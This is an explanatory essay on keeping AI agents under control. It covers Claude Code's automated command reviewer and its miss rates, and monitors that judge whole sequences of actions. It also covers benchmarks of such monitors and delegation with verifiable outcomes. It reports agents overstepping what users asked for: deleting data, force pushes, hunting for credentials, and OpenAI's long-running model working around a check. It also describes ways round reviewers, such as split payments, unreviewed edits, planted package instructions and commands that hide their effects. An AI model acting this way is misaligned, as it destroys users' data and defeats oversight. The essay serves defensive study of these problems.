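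In practice, most prompts tell the user little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that deployed products usually show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the approval designs it compares. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and counted user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a report could belong to both groups). One of their examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The reports show that both failures occur in real use, but the counts don't measure how often, because people chose to publish these reports.

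### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Supporters of automated review compare it with what users do now. Many users approve prompts by reflex or have turned them off, though a person who carefully examined every operation might do better than a model. A model can examine every command it receives as carefully at the end of a long session as at the start. Automated review also lets the agent work unattended for hours, which makes users less likely to disable review.

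Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for Team subscribers. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, except for the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends. It then approves most read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewer.

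The reviewer gets the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups such as file reads. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer that an operation is safe. It also removes the results of tool calls because they can contain planted instructions. The drawback is that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete `abc123`, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that identifier in a search or made it up.

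In the March design, review had two stages. A fast filter gave a one-word verdict on each operation and leaned towards blocking. If the verdict was to block, the same model examined the operation again, reasoning step by step, and could clear it. The reviewer's instructions are to judge an operation by its real effect. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate what the script does.

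The instructions also treat the user's request as authorizing only what it states, so anything the agent chooses for itself needs further permission. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. A force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, stays blocked unless the user names both the operation and the branch, and the approval normally covers only that one push.

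By default, the reviewer blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outside services, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Another rule covers removing any resource that holds data if the agent didn't create it during the session and the user didn't name it. In its March post, Anthropic also gives the example of an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other credentials, which the reviewer should block. These rules describe the PocketOS deletion almost step by step, but that agent ran in Cursor, so the case doesn't show whether auto mode would have applied them correctly.

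When the reviewer blocks an operation, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the next operation, auto mode resumes. An unattended run may have nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent keeps working without running the blocked operation.

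The user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer enforces these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost through context compaction, which shortens an agent's working record when it grows too long. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

### Error rates and later changes

In Anthropic's March tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless operations in a set of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's own employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

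The second stage of review accounts for many of these errors. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the real cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless operations, which would have interrupted users often. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce these interruptions. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force push that the user never mentioned.

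By August, Anthropic had given the reviewer more context about commands, including whether a code repository is public or private and whether a command such as `git reset --hard` would discard unsaved work. It had also added a rule that the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, and changed the default reviewing model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. In adversarial tests by Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no planted-instruction attack succeeded with auto mode on. Without it, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

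Anthropic also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Severity ran from 0 to 10, with 7 representing damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

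This evidence is closer to real use than the tester study but harder to interpret. Users chose their own mode, and those working on production systems may have preferred manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for such work. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm whichever reviewer they used. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flagged. If it flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if auto mode were no safer. The model that grades sessions may also miss the same harms as the model that reviewed the commands, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

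Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions on 14 August. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps, for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. The published data, as Anthropic notes on the same page, are specific to Claude Code, so they don't establish how well the reviewer handles operations in the other apps.

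### From one command to ten

A rate of 89% for a single command gives much less protection over many. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous commands over some period, and the reviewer has an independent 89% chance of catching each. The chance that it catches all ten is

0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

or about 31%. On average, 1.1 of the ten get through. The chance of catching every one falls below half at the sixth command. To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, a reviewer would need to catch about 99% of dangerous commands individually. The testers in Anthropic's study, at 13.6%, would on average have let through more than eight of the ten.

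The commands may not be independent. If all ten are nearly identical, the reviewer will probably catch them all or miss them all, so the chance of a clean record could be close to 89%. Assuming independence is more accurate when the commands come from different tasks, as they would for a company that runs many agents.

The calculation also matters within a single task, because agents tend to try another route when something blocks them. Claude Code limits this by returning the next decision to the user after three consecutive blocks. But if an agent makes three different attempts at the same harmful result, and the reviewer judges each independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. If the reviewer blocks all three, the user decides next, and may by then have got out of the habit of reading prompts.

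### Harm that the command doesn't show

These calculations assume that each command is dangerous on its own and that a reviewer could recognize the danger. Anthropic's study tested only such commands, so it provides little evidence about tasks in which every command looks harmless but the combination causes damage. For example, the 89% can't be applied to the deletion of the three copies of a dataset, because no single deletion was wrong on its own.

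Unlike a conventional prompt, an automated reviewer can consult the user's messages and the agent's earlier calls. In principle, it could notice that a file contains data the user wanted to keep private, or that two deletions have already happened. How well reviewers judge a whole sequence of actions is a separate question, and they can only judge operations that are sent to them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval systems against an attack that split a payment into small pieces. The attack succeeded every time when the policy allowed small payments without asking and set no limit on the total, and it failed every time when the policy included such a limit.

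Claude Code's exemption for file edits can also let harmful actions bypass review. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch, using 128 requests that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project that never reached the reviewer. For example, when a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file directly. Overall, the system missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. Among the 160 actions the reviewer examined, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests, they don't regard the result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. The tests also predate the August improvements, but the current documentation still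 exempts most edits in the working folder.

The day after Anthropic announced the new default, the software developer Simon Willison objected on his blog that a reviewer which catches 89% of harmful commands lets 11% through. He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists attacks, and he gave an example he thought no version could handle, in which a third-party package tells the agent to run `uvx fetch-model-files .` before the tests. The command seems to download files, but it runs a malicious program that sends the user's data to an attacker. Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

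Auto mode might stop this command, because its rules block downloading and running outside code, except for packages the project has already declared. If the malicious package were already declared, that exception would help the attacker. Willison's broader point is that a command's text may not reveal its effect, as in the Replit case.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this point with pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request, files and command, except that the program the command started was harmful in one and harmless in the other. For instance, `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a project. But the project's settings determine what "clean" deletes, so the same command can erase the source code in another folder. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

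The results fit this reasoning. Across 102 dangerous tasks, 71.6% ended in harm with no approval system, and 62.7% did with auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so these figures don't measure the version that Anthropic's customers use. The study also tested a much stricter reviewer that read the full conversation. It reduced harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of these tasks.

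Their own system, Caper, gives the reviewer the missing information. It runs the command in an isolated container with no network access and records which files the command changed, which credentials it read and what connections it attempted. A model then compares this report with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. With the report, the reviewer blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked a command in only 1.0% of the harmless twins. The method works for effects that stay inside the container. It can't safely try out a bank transfer, and a program that behaves differently on a second run could evade it.

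### When people should still review

In its August post, Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, the company conceded that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

This advice seems to conflict with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless it applies to people who review far fewer commands. An engineer who sees two production changes a week is in a better position to read them than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session. Fewer prompts would address fatigue, but the engineer would still need to see each command's effects. In a case from Wu and colleagues, a user asked an agent to update a database by running `make migrate`. The command updated the database but also dropped three tables,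 and auto mode let it through. Caper blocked it because a trial run showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Even an engineer who read the prompt carefully would have seen only the command they had asked for.

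## The case for judging whole sequences of actions

A trial run can show that a command would drop three tables, but not what the agent did earlier. If the agent read a confidential file twenty steps ago, that may be the only reason not to let it send an email now. Some researchers therefore argue that an organization should judge each proposed operation together with everything the agent has already done in the task, rather than on its own.

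### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Security researchers wrote rules of this kind long before AI agents existed. In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* gave a mathematical form to a rule that financial firms use to prevent conflicts of interest. The policy groups competing companies into classes, and a consultant may see the files of at most one company in each class. Young's university lecture *The Chinese Wall Policy* gives the example of a lawyer who advises American Airlines. Advising United Airlines as well could breach confidentiality, but advising McDonald's would not, because it doesn't compete with an airline.

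A fixed list of permissions can't express this policy, because the lawyer may open either airline's files at first, but once she opens one airline's files she may not open the other's. Under the rule in Sandhu's *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, a person may open a company's file if she has already read something from that company, or if she has read nothing from any company in its class.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it when necessary. The monitor has to rely on the steps so far, because it can't predict the program's future steps, as the paper points out, or observe other runs that might have happened instead. Basin (2012) summarizes the result as two conditions: the sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether a run complies, and a run that complies must never have broken the rule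 along the way. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that once a program has broken it, no later step can repair the violation.

The rule "never send email after reading a confidential file" meets both conditions. Schneider's security automaton, a formal device for enforcing such rules, moves between states as it observes each action. For this rule it needs two states. It starts in a "clean" state, where it permits email, and moves to an "exposed" state at the first confidential read. From then on, it stops the program before any email goes out. According to Basin, access rules that depend on history belong to this enforceable class.

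A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce the rule "The agent must eventually notify the customer", because the notice could always still come and the rule is never definitely broken. A deadline, such as notification within 50 steps, makes the rule enforceable. Later researchers showed that a monitor can enforce some additional rules if it can also suppress or insert actions.

### Policies on Paths

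*Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, March 2026) applies this idea to organizations that run many agents. It starts from the familiar problems that nobody can list an agent's operations in advance and that permitted operations can combine into a data leak. A content filter can find a social security number in an email, but it can't detect that the agent has just read a restricted database. Even a person who approves the email may be approving the last step of a path that already contains a violation.

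Kaptein and colleagues write each policy j as a function

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, with its registered purpose, owner and risk class. P_i is the path after i steps, including the input and output of each step. The proposed operation is s*, whose input is known but whose output isn't. Σ is information that all the organization's agents share, such as which of them has used which category of data. The result is the probability that carrying out s* would violate policy j. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision.

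The paper gives several example policies, five of which appear here.

| Policy | Score for the proposed operation | What it consults besides the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 1 if the operation would access personal data and no data check has run, otherwise 0 | Path |
| Approval | 1 if a high-risk agent would act outside the organization and no human approval is on record, otherwise 0 | Agent, path |
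| Data leaving the organization | If the operation sends data out, the highest sensitivity level read so far divided by the top level, otherwise 0 | Path, shared state |
| Information barrier | 1 if the agent has used data from one side of a barrier and the operation involves the other, otherwise 0 | Agent, path, shared state |
| Task length | Rises in proportion to the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum | Path |

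Access control fits the same formula. It returns 0 if the type of operation is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, whatever the path, the shared state or the operation's details. A permission to send email is therefore a path policy that returns the same value for every path. An instruction in a prompt doesn't fit the formula, because it doesn't evaluate operations.

As the paper states it, the approval policy accepts any human approval earlier in the path, so a person's consent to one message could permit a different message thirty steps later. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a stricter rule, which requires someone to have approved an action on an object before the agent takes any irreversible action on that object. It proposes enforcing such rules with MonPoly, an existing program that checks sequences of events against formal statements about time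 and order.

### Scoring one email

A policy engine combines the separate scores into one number for each step:

v = 1 − Π(1 − π_j)

The product covers all the policies, so v is the probability that the operation violates at least one of them. Depending on v, the engine lets the operation run, pauses to give the agent a hint or ask a person, or blocks the operation and ends the task.

Suppose sensitivity levels run from 0 to 5, and an agent preparing a report has read a file at level 4. It now proposes to email the report to someone outside the company. The policy on data leaving the organization gives 4/5, or 0.8. The agent has taken 15 of a maximum 50 steps, so the task-length policy gives 0.3. If no other policy applies,

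v = 1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.3) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

If the agent had read nothing sensitive, the same email at the same step would have scored 0.3. Access control would have scored the email 0 in both cases, because the agent is allowed to send email.

The organization tries to get as much useful work as possible from all its agents while keeping their combined expected violations within a risk budget, B. The budget limits the expected sum of tasks' scores at their final steps. According to Kaptein and colleagues, B = 0.1 means the organization tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment.

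### Problems with the score and the budget

Multiplying the terms is correct only if the violations are independent. Given only the two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.3, the chance of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, so 0.86 is off by at most 0.14. With many policies the error can be much larger. Twenty policies that each score 0.05 give a combined score of about 0.64, but if they all respond to the same danger, the true probability could be as low as 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues say that v "does not grow artificially" with the number of policies, but they later list as an open problem that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block.

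The individual scores also aren't probabilities. A file at level 4 of 5 doesn't have an 80% chance of leaving the company improperly, and a task that has used 15 of its 50 steps isn't 30% likely to violate anything. For B to mean what Kaptein and colleagues say it means, someone would have to calibrate the scores so that about 70% of operations scoring 0.7 turned out to be violations. They call calibration the central open problem, because it requires a large collection of paths in which people have marked the true violations. They describe a working policy engine from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. The engine treats the scores as measures of severity. Severity scores can still determine which operations to pause, but adding them up doesn't give an expected number of violations.

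Another problem is that the budget counts only the final step. Suppose the engine lets the email through, and the agent finishes by writing a line in an internal log. The log entry sends nothing outside the company, so the data policy returns 0, and the task-length policy gives 16/50, or 0.32. The task counts as 0.32 against the budget, although one of its steps scored 0.86. The paper reasons that each score already reflects the whole path, but that is true only of policies whose scores stay high after a dangerous step. Using the highest score from any step would fix the problem in this example.

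Kaptein and colleagues present their contribution as conceptual and report no experiment, so evidence that tracking history prevents harm has to come from other work. They recommend that organizations first run a new policy without enforcing it and compare its scores with a representative set of past tasks.

### A check on the next operation that knows the history

Supporters of per-operation checks can accept most of this argument and keep their method. A policy engine still has to evaluate one operation at a time, but if it records the relevant history, a check on the next operation can enforce a rule about the whole sequence.

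Kaptein and colleagues propose such a record themselves. Their engine keeps a few values, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps, and updates them as the agent works, so it doesn't have to reread the path at each step. They say this loses nothing for any of their example policies. *ActGov* (2026) similarly reduces the history to a finite set of records, which its engine reads instead of the full history.

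The argument that passing every check c(a) puts no limit on harm depended on c taking only the operation as input. If the check is instead c(a, S), where S is the recorded state, the argument no longer applies to harms that S tracks. For the company with three copies of a dataset, S can be the number of copies left. The engine permits a deletion only if S is at least 2, and it subtracts one from S in the same indivisible step. After two deletions S is 1, so the engine blocks the third.

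Keeping a running count of the copies gives the same result as taking a new inventory before each deletion, but the two methods fail in different circumstances. The count changes only when a deletion goes through the engine. If an employee deletes copy A by hand, the count stays at 3, and the engine will let the agent delete both remaining copies. A new inventory would show that only two copies were left. But inspecting the files can't show whether an agent has read one, because reading leaves a file unchanged. To detect earlier reads, the engine needs a record of the agent's actions.

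A running total is the same kind of recorded state, and it would catch the many small refunds in the earlier example. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) recommends adding a rule that checks such a total where none exists.

Tracking information is harder because an agent can copy, summarize or rename what it reads. Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers judged different approval displays, also built a monitor to track it. When an agent writes a file, the monitor treats the file as possibly containing anything the agent used as input. In the invoice example, `report.csv` stays linked to the raw invoice rows whatever its name, so the monitor can compare the file's origin with the instruction to send only summary totals. The monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

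Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 80 violations it could detect only by looking at earlier steps. They also removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered, and counted false alerts on a separate set of 120 harmless cases.

| Version of the monitor | Violations caught (of 80) | False alerts (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 |
| Without links between files | 48 | 6 |
| Without any accumulated history | 16 | 3 |
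| Without the user's own restrictions | 30 | 15 |
| Complete, but with gaps in the records it receives | 51 | 8 |

The drop from 69 to 16 is strong evidence that history matters for violations of this type. The monitor in the fourth row, which was given the history but not the user's prohibitions, missed more than half the violations and raised three times as many false alerts.

The monitor also prevented harm when Hossain and colleagues used it to block operations. Without it, two agents under attack carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs, compared with 6 and 7 when it was in use. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks with the monitor. When the records had gaps, blocking every operation marked "unknown" cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. The researchers wrote the test scenarios and used small models with about eight billion parameters, so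 the results may not hold for stronger agents in real companies.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, found a similar effect with no attacker involved. They gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted on its own, but the user had consented to only a limited total. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. Checking each action against the purpose of the task left 20 failures, a difference that chance could easily explain. A guard that tracked the total disclosure prevented all the failures and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

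All of these checks depend on seeing the agent's operations, and one script can contain many. *Tether* (2026) describes an engine that runs each proposed action in an isolated sandbox and observes its calls to the operating system. The engine then applies rules that depend on what the agent has already done, such as forbidding network access after it has read a sensitive file. If a single Python script reads the file and sends its contents, Tether can observe both steps.

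### Rules from outside the task

In these examples, the user or the organization states the limit. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, August 2026) addresses work that outside rules already govern, such as technical standards and medical protocols. It calls for "trajectory assurance", which would verify throughout a task that an agent's sequence of actions still satisfies those rules.

In one of their examples, an agent allocates capacity on a 5G mobile network. Operators can divide such a network into "slices", each reserved for a particular use, and the agent gradually lowers the priority of the public safety slice. Each reallocation passes its own check, but together they prevent the slice from recovering within the time the rules require. In the other example, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges. It has a good reason for each one, but together they violate the observation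 period set by the care pathway.

Neither example involves an attacker or a forbidden operation. A guard that records state could handle both if someone had written the rule. In the network example, it would need to know public safety's current capacity and how long that capacity has been below the required level. Lotfi and Karim argue that current guards fall short here. Many check each action with no memory of earlier ones. Programs that turn written standards into formal rules can't guarantee that the rules are complete or faithful to the standard. Other monitors learn from past behaviour, so they may not recognize a prohibited sequence that has never occurred. The paper sets out a research agenda but doesn't test a better system.

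### The AARM specification

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, tries to define what a commercial product should do. The specification requires a system to intercept each operation before it runs and judge it together with a growing record of the session:

C_n = C_{n−1} ∪ {a_n, o_n, δ_n}

The context C_n extends the previous record with the latest operation a_n, its output o_n, and signals δ_n that the system derives from them. These signals include the sensitivity of the data and how far the agent has moved from the original request. Errico recommends storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one, so that later tampering can be detected.

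Some operations, such as deleting the production database, are forbidden whatever the context. For the rest, the decision depends on context. Emailing an outsider is normally permitted, but the system should refuse it if the agent has read personal data. Deleting database records is normally forbidden, but the system may allow it, or ask a person, if the user requested "clean up my test data". When the evidence is unclear, as when an agent tries to change a password outside the usual maintenance period, the system should defer the operation until it has more information.

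A sample rule in the specification blocks email if the recipient is outside the company and the session has involved personal data. It would stop an agent asked to summarize sales for the company's leaders from emailing customer data to a partner instead. It would also stop a customer service agent from emailing any customer whose account it had looked up, because the rule depends on whether the agent has seen personal data, not on whose data it was. To allow those emails, an organization would need a more precise label or an exception for replies. The system could also judge whether each email fits the request, but that would be less predictable than a fixed rule.

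### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an attempt to judge whole sequences of actions in practice. The company had trained a model to work unsupervised for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company, where it took unwanted actions that tests before deployment hadn't revealed. In some cases it worked around a check. Kaptein and colleagues had assumed four months earlier that current agents wouldn't do this. OpenAI paused access to the model.

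OpenAI concluded that, for work lasting hours or weeks, it needed to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is permitted. It built a monitor that reviews the sequence as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and gave users a better view of long sessions. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well over long tasks, so it trained the new model to retain them.

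OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before taking effect. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

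The account supports the view that long tasks need this kind of monitoring, but it provides little evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI doesn't give the number of situations, the share of actions caught before and after, or the rate of false alarms. It says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that the company has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. A replay also doesn't exactly reproduce the original, because the model may act differently the second time. The good record since access resumed could be due as much to the additional training as to the monitor.

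### How well models judge a path

OpenAI's account gives no numbers, but several benchmarks from 2026 do, though for other models. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can stop an agent at the right time. They generated 1,139 paths in which danger builds up over several steps, and marked in each the first sign of risk and the point at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one path, the first sign is a notice that some files are tagged "critical asset", and the point of no return is the agent's command to delete them all without confirmation.

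For a perfect result, the model had to intervene between these two points and identify the exact type of risk. The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, did this in 40.74% of paths, and the average was 28.22%. The usual error was to stop the agent too early, before any sign of risk had appeared, which happened in 46.61% of paths on average. Late interventions averaged only 0.44%. Stopping early prevents the harm, but a monitor that often stops an agent for no visible reason would interrupt a lot of useful work.

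Sun and colleagues also replaced alarming words with neutral ones. The open-weight models then lost most of their ability to intervene in time, which suggests that they had been reacting to the alarming words. The leading closed models lost less of it. All 16 models are older than the one that now reviews commands in Claude Code, so the best current result may be higher.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) used longer paths, averaging 24 steps, and excluded attackers. The danger comes from the agent's own mistakes, such as sending private notes to the wrong contact after failing to confirm the recipient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at distinguishing risky paths from safe ones, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. When it also had to find the risky steps and name the exact type of error, its score fell to 36, even though an answer within three steps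 of the right one counted. A model can therefore flag a risky path without identifying which operation to block. Because models judged only completed paths, the test doesn't show whether they would have detected the danger in time.

Most other tests are less demanding. *ATBench* (2026) labels each completed path as a whole, safe or unsafe, and its paths average about nine steps. *StepSafe* (2026) measures whether a monitor intervenes by the step at which harm occurs, but notes that its test paths contain few actions before that point. So neither shows how a monitor would do on a task with hundreds of steps.

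*MANTRA* (2026), which tested whether agents followed written procedures, offers some evidence that complicated rules about order may seldom be necessary. In 76% of the failed checks, a required step was missing, and agents rarely took the right steps in the wrong order. A simple record of which steps had happened would catch most of these failures. This would still be a check on the path, because inspecting the next operation alone would not reveal that the agent had skipped an earlier one.

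### Where the record falls short

A rule about a sequence, like a rule about one operation, covers only what somebody has thought of. Looking at earlier actions may also add little. In the Cost Explorer outage, Kiro's deletion of the environment was wrong because customers were using the service, not because of anything Kiro is known to have done earlier. An engine would have needed a rule about whether customers were using the service. A model that reads the sequence without fixed rules might recognize an unforeseen danger, but its decisions would be harder to predict or reproduce.

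Another weakness is that the data must be labeled correctly before the agent reads it. If someone stores a salary list without marking it confidential, its sensitivity level is 0, and the policy on data leaving the organization gives an email containing the list a score of 0. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies cases in which an action breaks company policy but the agent can't see the fact that makes it a violation. A longer record of the agent's steps doesn't help if none of them revealed that fact. The engine needs access to the company's own information about its data, customers and staff.

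An agent's history can also be split across separate records. Suppose one agent reads a confidential file and saves a summary, and the next day a second agent emails the summary to a client. If each task starts with an empty record, the second agent's path contains nothing sensitive. The shared state Σ can prevent this if the summary keeps the file's label. It can also enforce a barrier between a bank's advisers and its traders when an agent on one side delegates work to an agent on the other. In Kyvvu's engine, however, the shared state takes time to update, so the engine may miss violations when many agents run at once. If an agent passes work to another company's agent, there may be no shared state at all.

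Longer tasks also produce more false alarms. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues raised false alarms in 5 of 120 harmless cases, or about 4.2%. If errors were independent, a harmless task with ten checks would have a 35% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with fifty would have an 88% chance. Errors within a task probably cluster, which would make these figures too high, but the risk still grows with each check.

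Some rules also become stricter as the task goes on, because the highest sensitivity level in a record never falls. If an agent reads a level 4 file at its third step, every external message for the rest of the task scores at least 0.8, including messages unrelated to the file. Tracking the origin of each file separately is more precise, but a message the model writes itself could draw on anything it has read, so a cautious monitor still has to treat the message as sensitive.

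### Harm that no single path shows

Pandey and colleagues identify a kind of violation that even a complete and correct record of the path can't reveal. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free, but the user's appointment is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are proper because both slots are free. But the choice depends on the reason for the appointment, so a recipient who knew the pattern could infer the interview.

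The rule requires two runs with the same purpose and the same free slots to disclose the same thing. A single run can't break this rule, because the rule compares two runs. So a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these violations, however intelligent it is. This is one of the limits in Schneider's account, where a monitor has no information about other runs that might have happened.

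Pandey and colleagues confirmed the effect with nine models. When the models judged the steps of each run separately, eight never blocked the leak in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it in three. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged it every time and one flagged it in 17 of the 30. The researchers had constructed the leak, so these results don't show that agents leak information this way in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't leak information this way in any of 80 runs of a similar task.

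An organization worried about such leaks can test an agent offline by changing only the private detail and comparing the results. It can also withhold the detail. If an assistant receives only a list of free and busy times, the reason for an appointment can't influence the time it offers, even when knowing the reason would help it choose a more convenient one.

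## The case for agreeing the outcome before work begins

Rules about the steps an agent may take address bad results only indirectly. A more direct approach is for a person to approve, before the agent starts, a description of how things should be when it finishes. Software then compares the actual result with that description. The strict version of this view is that a person shouldn't delegate a task in its current form if nobody can check the result.

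The head of a company may be unable to judge a storage command, but she can easily say that every dataset needs two good copies. That requirement covers every command that could destroy a copy, including ones she has never heard of, and she has to approve it only once. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than single operations, which suggests that people judge larger proposals more actively. Huang notes that some software development tools already ask users to approve an end state before the agent writes any code.

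### Splitting a task until someone can check each part

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), develops this idea into a general rule called "contract-first decomposition". A person or agent may hand over a task only if its outcome can be precisely verified. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part can be checked by an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

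The storage task could be split into an inventory, a list of proposed deletions and the deletions themselves. Software can check the inventory by recounting, calculate how much the proposed deletions would save, and compare the files before and after the deletions. A fourth part is deciding which datasets the company no longer needs. A program can't check that decision, so a person still makes it.

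Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to verify part of a task. The delegator can inspect the result directly, or have a trusted third party, such as an auditing agent or a human expert, inspect it. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input without revealing the data. Several agents can also each check the result, with a reward for those who agree with the majority. Huang summarizes the paper as saying that nobody should assign a task unless its outcome can be verified automatically. The paper is less strict, since it accepts human experts as verifiers and allows tasks that are hard to verify if the agent is highly trusted or the delegator pays for close oversight.

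A task done in parts needs a separate check on its final state, because every part can pass its own check while the whole task fails. Suppose one agent cuts the storage bill by $2,500 a month and passes its check. A second agent has to make the company's reports load faster, and it passes by storing extra copies that cost $3,000 a month. Together they raise the storage bill by $500 a month. Tomašev and colleagues describe a hostile version of this problem, in which someone divides a harmful project into pieces that look innocent, and the harm emerges only when the results are combined.

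### Delegation Capability Tokens

The same paper proposes limiting the authority given to each part with a Delegation Capability Token, which adds conditions to an ordinary credential. In the paper's example, a token gives read-only access to one project's folder in a file-storage service. An agent that passes part of its work to another agent can add further conditions, so the next agent has less authority.

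In the storage task, the agent taking the inventory would get a token that gives it read-only access to everything. The agent making the deletions would get one that works only on the approved copies. But a token doesn't verify the outcome, so if the approved list contains all three copies of a dataset, the agent can delete all three.

This is all a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments and call their examples of the protocol "merely illustrative". Some of the components exist, including macaroons, a 2014 design for credentials with built-in conditions. The protocols that agents use today lack the rest. According to the paper, the Model Context Protocol gives an agent full use of a tool, with no built-in way to restrict it to reading. A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, accepts a task as complete when the agent marks it complete.

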